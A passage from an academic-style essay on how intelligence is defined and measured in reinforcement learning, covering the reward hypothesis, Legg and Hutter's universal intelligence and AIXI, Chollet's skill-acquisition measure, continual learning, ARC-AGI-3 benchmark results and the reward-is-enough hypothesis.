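Some of the axioms are more plausible as requirements of rationality than others. Transitivity is hard to reject, because someone whose preferences go round in a circle can't settle on a best option. The example of the coin toss that changes what the agent should do gives good support to independence too, at least for a single agent. It is much less clear why it would be irrational to decline to compare justice with happiness, or to refuse to trade safety for any amount of profit. The fifth axiom isn't a requirement of rationality, since wanting a patient to have exactly one dose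 isn't irrational. The reply is therefore reasonable against constraints on expected totals, but not against every counterexample.

### Rewards as a notation

Abel and Ho compare goals to language, where a sentence has both a grammatical form and a meaning. In this comparison, rewards are the form, and their meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward would turn it into 14 without changing which policies are better.

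Different rewards can therefore express the same goal, just as an active sentence and its passive version can have the same meaning. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the rewards but not the ranking of policies. Some ways of expressing a goal are easier to use than others with the same meaning. Abel and Ho note that "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less".

On this view, the reward hypothesis is a claim about how much one notation can express. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start with the notation or with the meaning. If it starts with rewards, a goal is whatever a reward function picks out, and the hypothesis is trivially true. If it starts with preferences, the counterexamples count, and the hypothesis is false for Markov rewards over a fixed state. (Abel and Ho slightly overstate the 2021 result when they summarise it as showing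 that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. In an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.)

They list eleven ways to write down a goal and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. These eight include constraints, absolute priorities, and temporal logic, which has terms such as "always" and "eventually". A designer could use temporal logic to require exactly one dose without working out any rewards. Markov reward remains the standard choice largely because it works well with dynamic programming.

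## Intelligence measured as reward across many environments

J(π) measures how well a policy does in one environment with one reward. Extending it to a measure of intelligence requires a definition that ties intelligence to goals. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gives the usual definition, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the ...". Sutton gives the same definition in a conversation published by AIhub.

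Bowling and colleagues combine this definition with the reward hypothesis to argue that reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. They add that it may also be necessary, since if the hypothesis holds, a system that can achieve any goal must be maximising expected reward, at least implicitly. The previous section gave reasons to doubt the hypothesis, and McCarthy didn't regard the definition as finished. McCarthy answers "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that doesn't refer to human intelligence, because researchers can't say in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. McCarthy also complains that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. Expected return can't measure that difference, because it depends only on what the agent does.

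### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose a thermostat gets a reward of 1 for each step the room is comfortable. If turning the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm keeps the room comfortable all the time, the thermostat's policy is optimal, and no agent can have a higher J. A lookup table that lists the best action for every state is also optimal.

In a 2016 piece summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton considers whether a thermostat has a goal and borrows an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. On this view a thermostat can have a goal, so objecting that it has none does not solve the problem.

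A better response is to change the environment and see how the reward changes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" is right half the time, and a player who keeps count of the results can't do better. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up on 81% of rounds and one head on 18%. Always guessing "one" then earns an average of 18 cents a round, while a player who keeps count soon learns to guess "two" and earns an average of 81 cents.

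### Legg and Hutter's measure

After surveying definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it, which they call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, so an environment may involve chance. Each one comes with its own rewards and therefore its own goal.
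- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. It plays the part of J, but has no discount.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
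- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit.

Legg and Hutter rejected a discount factor because each γ would give a different measure of intelligence, and because any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In one example, an agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting on step k earns 2^(−k−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down on step k earns 2^(−k). Over the first two steps, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding down earns 0.25. The available rewards halve at every step, as they would with γ = 0.5, so the preference for early rewards is built into the environment instead of the formula.

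There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and continues with 58. An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty, however. If a world has very intricate patterns but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal.

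Here is the calculation for two agents, X and Y, if there were only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | X's reward | Y's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

X scores 0.225 + 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.278, and Y scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.028 = 0.253. Y does better in two of the three environments and has the higher unweighted average, but X has the higher total because it does better in the simplest environment.

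Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks familiar agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

A drawback of the same arithmetic is that any single complex task barely affects an agent's score. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Any single task as complex as the ones people pay for would add about as little.

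### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier, is the agent with the highest possible score. It is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that gives each computable environment μ a probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). At every step, AIXI raises the probability of environments that predicted its history well and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

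AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Suppose only two environments are possible, with complexities 2 and 3, and the agent's first button press determines its total reward. Pressing left earns 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, and pressing right does the reverse. Left scores 1/4 and right scores 1/8, so AIXI presses left. If it is actually in the more complex environment, it earns 0, while an agent that always presses right earns 1.

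*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. This is nearly true by construction. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence for the measure.

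### The score cannot be computed

No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although they can only check for some regularities. A test of intelligence could similarly approximate Υ by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results by the programs' lengths. Legg and Veness (2011) call even this "not straightforward" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

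A practical test would need only a good approximation, but even a lookup table can be one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a discounted version of the measure and prove that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The table stores what AIXI would do for a fixed number of initial steps, after which the agent can do anything. At γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight. Even with only two possible signals from the environment at each step, the table would need about 18 trillion entries, and there is no general method for filling them in. The table still exists mathematically, and it would be almost as intelligent as AIXI by this measure.

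The lookup table problem was the reason for moving beyond a single environment, but it also arises when reward is measured across many. If a machine can solve a huge range of problems, Legg and Hutter write, "We simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their position is consistent, but it abandons the word "computational" in McCarthy's definition of intelligence.

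### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the chosen one is called the reference machine. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. For many purposes the constant doesn't matter, but here it appears in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

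Suppose a different reference machine gives environments A, B and C complexities of 5, 3 and 2 instead of 2, 3 and 5. No complexity has changed by more than 3 bits, and the agents are the same. But X now scores 0.028 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.103 and Y scores 0.016 + 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.341, so Y wins easily.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change like this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how large it can be, mainly by using what they call a dogmatic prior. Such a prior can be built for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. In that example, a trap environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The prior comes from a reference machine that gives the trap ten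 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

For an AIXI built on this machine, acting is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the ordinary mixture would give it the maximum reward of 1. AIXI therefore does nothing whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing. It never learns whether the trap is real, because the trap and the ordinary mixture produce identical observations until it acts. In a task that rewards correct predictions, a dogmatic prior could make AIXI predict only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing.

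AIXI built on one machine and scored on another can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score on a machine chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limited resources, from acting at all.

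Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment, unless the two do equally well in all of them. Wherever two agents first choose different actions, some environment gives the maximum reward for one choice and none for the other, and another environment does the opposite. A universal Turing machine that puts enough weight on the right environment can therefore reverse any ranking.

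These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by favouring machines that others can simulate with short programs, but this approach had no solution. Requiring a short translation from some trusted machine doesn't help much either. The dogmatic machine in the example can run the original machine's programs with only 4 extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. Somebody would also still have to choose the trusted machine.

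According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration such as Thompson sampling can alleviate AIXI's failure to learn. This doesn't fix the intelligence measure, however, because under weights that favour doing nothing, an agent that explores more would get a lower score.

It seems fair to treat universal intelligence as a family of scores, one for each reference machine. Legg and Hutter may be right that the scores from most simple machines would rank most pairs of agents that people want to compare in the same order, but that is a conjecture.

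### Simplicity, scale and time

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to weighting environments by simplicity, whichever machine is used to measure it. They welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They accept that simplicity matters when comparing how much computation algorithms need, and they cite recent work that defends Occam's razor in machine learning without assuming that the truth is simple.

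For the weights to add up to a finite number, environments must on the whole count for less as their programs get longer, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each bit, or reducing it from the first bit. Weights that rose up to a million bits and fell only afterwards would be equally valid mathematically, and would give chess more weight than a coin toss.

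Dominitz and Manski would first discard any option that does no better than some other option in any possible environment and worse in at least one. They hold that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the rest. This standard leaves X and Y unranked, because each does better somewhere. Given Leike and Hutter's result, the same is true of any two agents that differ in performance, unless one first narrows down the environments. Somebody who rejects the weights therefore still has to make a judgement about which environments matter.

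The scale of an environment's rewards, as well as its weight, affects how much it counts. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula assumes environments can be compared and combined into a single measure. If we halve every reward in environment A, the ranking of policies within A stays the same, but X's total falls to 0.166 and Y's to 0.191, so Y now has the higher total. The full sum contains both versions of A as separate environments, so the outcome depends on which version has the shorter program.

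Weighting rewards over time raises a similar problem. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks without a fixed end have no uniquely correct trade-off between early and late rewards, so AIXI needs a horizon or a discount before it is fully defined. Bounding the total reward avoids specifying either explicitly, but Legg and Hutter suggest that a discount could enforce the bound. They find weights of 1/i² for step i attractive because these weights don't impose a single time scale. After k steps, about half of the remaining weight falls within the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. These weights are still a choice, and different ones could change which agent scores highest.

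### The measure in Google DeepMind's 2026 report

*From AGI to ASI*, which appeared in June 2026, uses universal intelligence to describe where AI might be heading. Genewein and colleagues place systems on a continuum:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they suggest tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years.
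- Universal AI, meaning AIXI, is the end of the scale.

They use the measure to support the idea that intelligence is a matter of degree and has an upper limit that can be described mathematically. They call this use "not literal" and don't calculate anyone's score. They say the fair comparison for AIXI is a learning algorithm, not a trained model, because AIXI learns from scratch. A more specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but they expect AIXI to win eventually as the set grows broader, provided it has the same training data.

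AIXI gives an upper bound on what an agent can learn from a given amount of data, but it ignores how much computation the learning takes, so it is of little use for predicting how far machines can get in practice. Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force approximations would need very rapid growth in computing power to produce steady gains in intelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build a modern engine.

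They acknowledge other shortcomings. Progress in AI has mostly not come from this theory. AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable, so it can't reason about itself or another AIXI, although a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in ours.

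The report understates how much the choice of reference machine matters. It says that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with constant overhead, and that it may matter in practice. That constant limits the effect of the choice on Kolmogorov complexity and prediction, but Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee exists for AIXI, so the choice matters in theory too.

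### Definitions without reward

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence without relying on reward, as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more. A set of judges, human or automatic, gives each item a score between 0 and 1. The system is ε-intelligent for that concept if no judge's overall score for the new items differs from its score for the originals by more than ε. For instance, suppose the judges score pictures in the style of a film studio. If the largest gap for any judge is 0.03, with 0.80 for the real pictures and 0.77 for the imitations, the system passes at ε = 0.05.

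Ng treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one facet of this idea, in which the concept is "behaviour that maximises reward" and the reward signal is the judge. The definition also covers image generators, which have no obvious environment or goal. But a photocopier that reproduces the originals has a gap of 0. Ng accepts that systems that rely heavily on memory can count as intelligent. A stricter judge could penalise copies, but the definition would then depend largely on the choice of judges.

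Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes the other way and makes memorisation the mark of its absence. Choi's intelligence density is

log₂(number of independent outputs) / (length of the system's description in bits)

where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01, and larger tables do worse. A table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. By contrast, suppose a 1,000-bit program can give 2ⁿ independent answers to problems of size n. Its density is n/1,000, which is 0.1 at n = 100 and 10 at n = 10,000. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit in this way.

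Choi's measure gives a very low score to the giant table that Legg and Hutter would call intelligent, and it fits McCarthy's interest in mechanisms better than their measure does. But a program that repeats its input can have a higher density than one that multiplies, because it is very short and has an unlimited number of independent outputs. Choi can answer that density is always relative to a domain, and that the first program can only copy. A single score for a whole system would then require deciding how much copying counts compared with multiplication. Legg and Hutter made the same kind of decision when they chose 2^(−K(μ)) to weight environments.

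## Whether intelligence lies in scoring well or in learning

Defining intelligence as the ability to raise expected reward through experience requires more than J(π), because J(π) measures the expected discounted reward from following a policy, regardless of how the policy was produced. If a programmer writes down a perfect chess policy and a machine learns the same policy over a million games, J is the same for both.

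Suppose three machines each play 100 games and get a reward of 1 for a win. One is a ready-made player, which plays perfect chess and never changes. The other two start as novices, and each loses 10 games while it learns and then wins every time. When the rules change, one novice spends another 10 games learning, while the other has stopped learning for good. Their total wins are:

| Machine | Ordinary chess throughout | New rules every 20 games |
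|---|---|---|
| Ready-made player | 100 | 20 |
| Novice that keeps learning | 90 | 50 |
| Novice that learns once | 90 | 10 |

(In the last column, the first 20 games are ordinary chess.) By the hundredth game of ordinary chess, all three play equally well, so their final policies have the same J.

### Scoring the whole life

One remedy is to count reward from the first game, in an environment the agent doesn't know. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. A learner is then a policy whose actions depend on what has happened so far, so J applies to it without a new formula. Regret and universal intelligence both account for learning in this way.

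If the two columns of the table are equally likely, the machines average 60, 70 and 50 wins, so the novice that keeps learning is best. If ordinary chess is more than 75% likely, the ready-made player is best. As with universal intelligence, the ranking depends on how much weight each environment gets.

The discount determines how much slow learning lowers J. Suppose the games of ordinary chess continue for ever. With γ = 0.9 per game, J is 10 for the ready-made player and about 3.5 for either novice. With γ = 0.999, it is 1,000 and about 990. All three players have the same average reward, so average reward is a poor objective for anyone who wants to penalise slow learning.

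Scoring a machine over its whole life still gives full credit for knowledge that a programmer put in. The programmer could store perfect play for all five sets of rules, along with a way to recognise which set applies. The machine would then win almost every game in both columns while learning hardly anything. Giving it full credit is right for someone who cares only about achieving goals.

### Chollet's measure

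Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that scoring well is the wrong measure of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. The same inference doesn't work for machines. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that people use in chess. Researchers hoped that a machine would need them too in order to become a chess champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and its builders had learned little that applied beyond similar board games.

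Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. For example, a table could store a good action for each of a vast number of situations and treat any new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, although it barely generalises. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

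Chollet therefore separates the system that learns from the program it produces. The system trains on a task and outputs a program, which then faces new situations without the system's help. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence. The full formula averages this over the ways training might go and over a chosen range of tasks, and gives more weight to tasks that people value more. Skill is the program's expected score. The other terms compare amounts of information with the length of the shortest program that performs well enough:

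- Priors are the fraction of that solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies, as a fraction of the solution's length. Information the system has already absorbed doesn't count, but if a slow learner has to see something twice, it counts twice.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

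Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. In training, −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "true if above 0" fits both, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, has the label "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule that fits the training data also fits every later case, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score.

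Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and the difficulty is 0.5. Two learners each start with 100 of those bits and reach a skill of 1. The first absorbs the remaining 900 bits the first time it sees them, and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The second has to see them twice, and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 1.8), or about 0.26. The ready-made chess player starts with the whole solution, so its difficulty is 0 and it scores 0 however well it plays.

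The measure separates the two novices less well. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the system starts afresh on each task. The novice that learns once would then start afresh with every new set of rules and score the same as the one that keeps learning. Chollet says one could extend the formula to learning over a whole lifetime.

Like universal intelligence, the measure relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. Chollet thinks that human intelligence is itself specialised, so a useful measure has to start from a particular range of tasks, and that for now we can assess only the tasks that matter to people. Chollet doesn't present the measure as the one true definition of intelligence.

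*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects to treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence. Efficiency at acquiring skill is a flow, like income, whereas the ability a system already has is a stock, like wealth. A trained system that no longer learns has zero efficiency but still has some intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also prefers a definition that doesn't depend on continued improvement. It combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

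Chollet argues that a finished program is only the output of intelligence, and is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof. This is persuasive for a table of chess moves, but less so for a doctor who can no longer form lasting memories but still diagnoses unfamiliar cases well. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, takes a view that seems about right. The speaker doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skill but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

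### Learning that never stops

Both approaches so far allow an agent to finish learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues call this the field's second dogma. Researchers tend to assume that a good agent will practice backgammon or Go until it plays optimally, and can then stop learning. The paper proposes treating learning as adaptation instead, with agents that keep improving.

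*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), classified continual reinforcement learning problems by how the environment changes over time. Under the 2023 definition, a problem instead qualifies if the best agents never stop learning.

To make this precise, Abel and colleagues choose a set of behaviours, called a basis, and describe an agent as switching between them in response to its experience. An agent has stopped learning once it reaches a point after which it will always follow the same behaviour. A continual learner never reaches such a point.

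For example, suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, with a 0.1% chance at each step that they swap. An agent that always pulls the same lever averages 0.5 per step in the long run. An agent that changes levers whenever it gets 0 misses one reward per swap and averages about 0.999. If the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", this second agent never stops learning, and no agent that settles on one lever can match it.

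The 2023 paper includes a similar experiment with Q-learning. The agent moved around a grid whose walls and rewards came from one of ten hidden MDPs, again with a 0.1% chance of a change at each time step. One version kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned more reward on average. In a fixed environment, shrinking the step size allows Q-learning to converge, but here it prevented the agent from keeping up with the changes.

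Under this definition, whether an agent learns depends on the choice of basis. If we add "change levers after a 0" to the basis, the agent in the example follows a single behaviour from the start, so it never learns. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, some change of basis always turns a continual problem into an ordinary one. They reply that any definition of learning probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that practical limits usually suggest one. For a neural network, each setting of the weights can be one behaviour in the basis. With that basis, a language model with fixed weights has stopped learning, even if it adapts during a conversation.

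An agent can also keep learning for ever without learning well. One that alternates between the levers never settles, but it earns only 0.5 per step. The definition needs a measure of performance to pick out the best agents, and Abel and colleagues suggest average reward or expected discounted reward, so their definition complements J rather than replacing it. In the chess example, the ready-made player is perfect and has nothing to learn as long as the rules never change. If they keep changing for ever, the novice that keeps learning wins half its games and the other two machines eventually win none.

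### Evolution without a fixed objective

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that *Three Dogmas* recommends adaptation without defining it, and they look to evolution for a definition. In their account, evolution combines a process that improves organisms by a standard, fitness, with a process that produces variety without aiming at anything.

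Hamidi and Deacon describe three sources of variety in evolution. Organisms escape competition by finding new niches. They also change their surroundings, which changes what they have to adapt to. Finally, selection often requires only that an organism be good enough to survive and reproduce, so many different designs can persist. Evolution usually works over generations, but Hamidi and Deacon cite theories in which patterns of activity in a single brain copy themselves, vary and compete. They argue that optimisation suits problems that somebody has already specified, while open-ended search can produce new solutions and even new objectives.

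They also argue that no single reward can represent this kind of goal. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, so they conclude that evolution violates completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes are comparable. This doesn't follow. A survival threshold ranks surviving above not surviving, and completeness allows any number of ties. A reward of 1 for surviving and 0 otherwise would express it. The lack of a common ranking for grass and grasshoppers shows that evolution has no single winner, not that either organism has incomparable goals.

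Their second argument is that needs such as a safe body temperature act as constraints, and constraints can violate the independence axiom. This is true of a limit on expected risk, as in the earlier example of profit and safety. But if crossing a limit kills the animal, maximising its probability of survival, which is an expected value, already takes the limit into account.

The argument about search is better, because trying things for their novelty may free an agent from a policy that no small change improves. A defender of J can accept this and treat novelty as a means to more reward. The evolutionary account also provides no way to compare the intelligence of agents in different niches. *A Matter of Time* (2026) does propose a numerical measure, which extends Chollet's to living things. It multiplies the skill an organism gains by how well it keeps itself viable, then divides the result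 by the data, energy, development and time required.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known attempt to test learning directly is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and must even work out what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. They rely only on ideas people seem to have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Most games are private, so developers can't train on them.

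The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes, including those it spends on finding out how the game works:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% on that game. An agent can reason for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

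The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes all of them. The baseline for each level is the median performance among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it.

In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Results since then have depended heavily on how the model connects to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

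| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The November score on the standard set-up comes from ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that set-up, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2's best score in ARC Prize's results table is 97.72%.

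TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing histories tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had scored only 7.8% on the standard set-up, and three times that is about 23%, so the model evidently matters too and TNW's headline goes too far. The adapter also gives the model no instructions on how to play. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted score is arguably the fairer comparison with them, though it shouldn't be compared with another model's standard score.

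These results are impressive under the first approach, which scores the agent's whole life. The benchmark counts every action from first contact with an unfamiliar game, so slow learning lowers the score. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the median human. It found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The model did this partly by writing the rules of each game as compact logical statements and planning with them.

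The scores are harder to interpret on Chollet's measure, because they cover skill and part of experience but not priors. A frontier model was trained on far more text, code and games than any person has seen, and some of that training may have helped. The foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the colour code from its older puzzles although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark, which suggests that the training data included such puzzles. Keeping the new games private prevents memorisation, but developers can still train on large numbers of similar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A system that scores 100% therefore learns new games of this type in about as few actions as capable people do, but it may not make equally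 good use of what it knew beforehand.

The scores are weakest as evidence of learning that never stops. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. While playing, it tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its weights do not change in response to the test games. The agent learns nothing from these games if the basis is the set of possible weights, but it learns throughout if the basis is a set of fixed sequences of moves. Either way, each game ends after a few levels, and an agent could score 100% without carrying anything from one game to the next.

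## Whether maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence

Silver and colleagues propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis, under which abilities such as perception, planning and language arise because they help an agent collect reward, so nobody has to give the agent a separate goal for each one. The hypothesis is meant to explain how agents acquire their abilities, whereas a measure of intelligence can rank agents without explaining this.

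### The argument

The argument has three steps:

- A rich environment, such as the natural world, demands many abilities from any agent that collects a lot of reward there.
- An agent that maximises its reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
- The most general way to get such an agent is to let it learn by trial and error.

"Reward Is Enough" uses as its main example a squirrel that is rewarded for avoiding hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels so that they don't steal the nuts.

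An agent needs an ability to maximise reward only if the ability increases the return. Suppose a squirrel buries 100 nuts and thieves find 40 of them. If the squirrel also digs fake stores, thieves find only 10, but the digging uses energy worth 5 nuts. The return is 60 without deception and 85 with it, so the best policy is deceptive. On an island with no thieves, the fake stores would lower the return from 100 to 95, so the best policy would not include them.

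The main example from AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its reward is 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these skills from one reward, along with some that nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing influence against territory.

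It also learned to play safe when ahead, because a win by half a point gets the same reward as a win by fifty. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a cautious move with a 95% chance of a narrow win has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while a bold move with an 85% chance of a crushing win has one of only 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can also define an ability better than a specialised goal does. For example, researchers usually train perception by minimising classification errors. Suppose a swimmer meets 100 floating objects, of which 99 are logs and one is a crocodile. A classifier that labels everything a log is 99% accurate, while one that spots the crocodile but mistakes 10 logs for crocodiles is 90% accurate. If the reward is −1,000 for swimming into a crocodile and −1 for avoiding a log, a swimmer using the first classifier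 receives −1,000 and a swimmer using the second receives −10.

Social skill is a similar case. Game theorists often look for an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which earns 0 on average against anyone. But against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. An agent that maximises reward would find and use this weakness.

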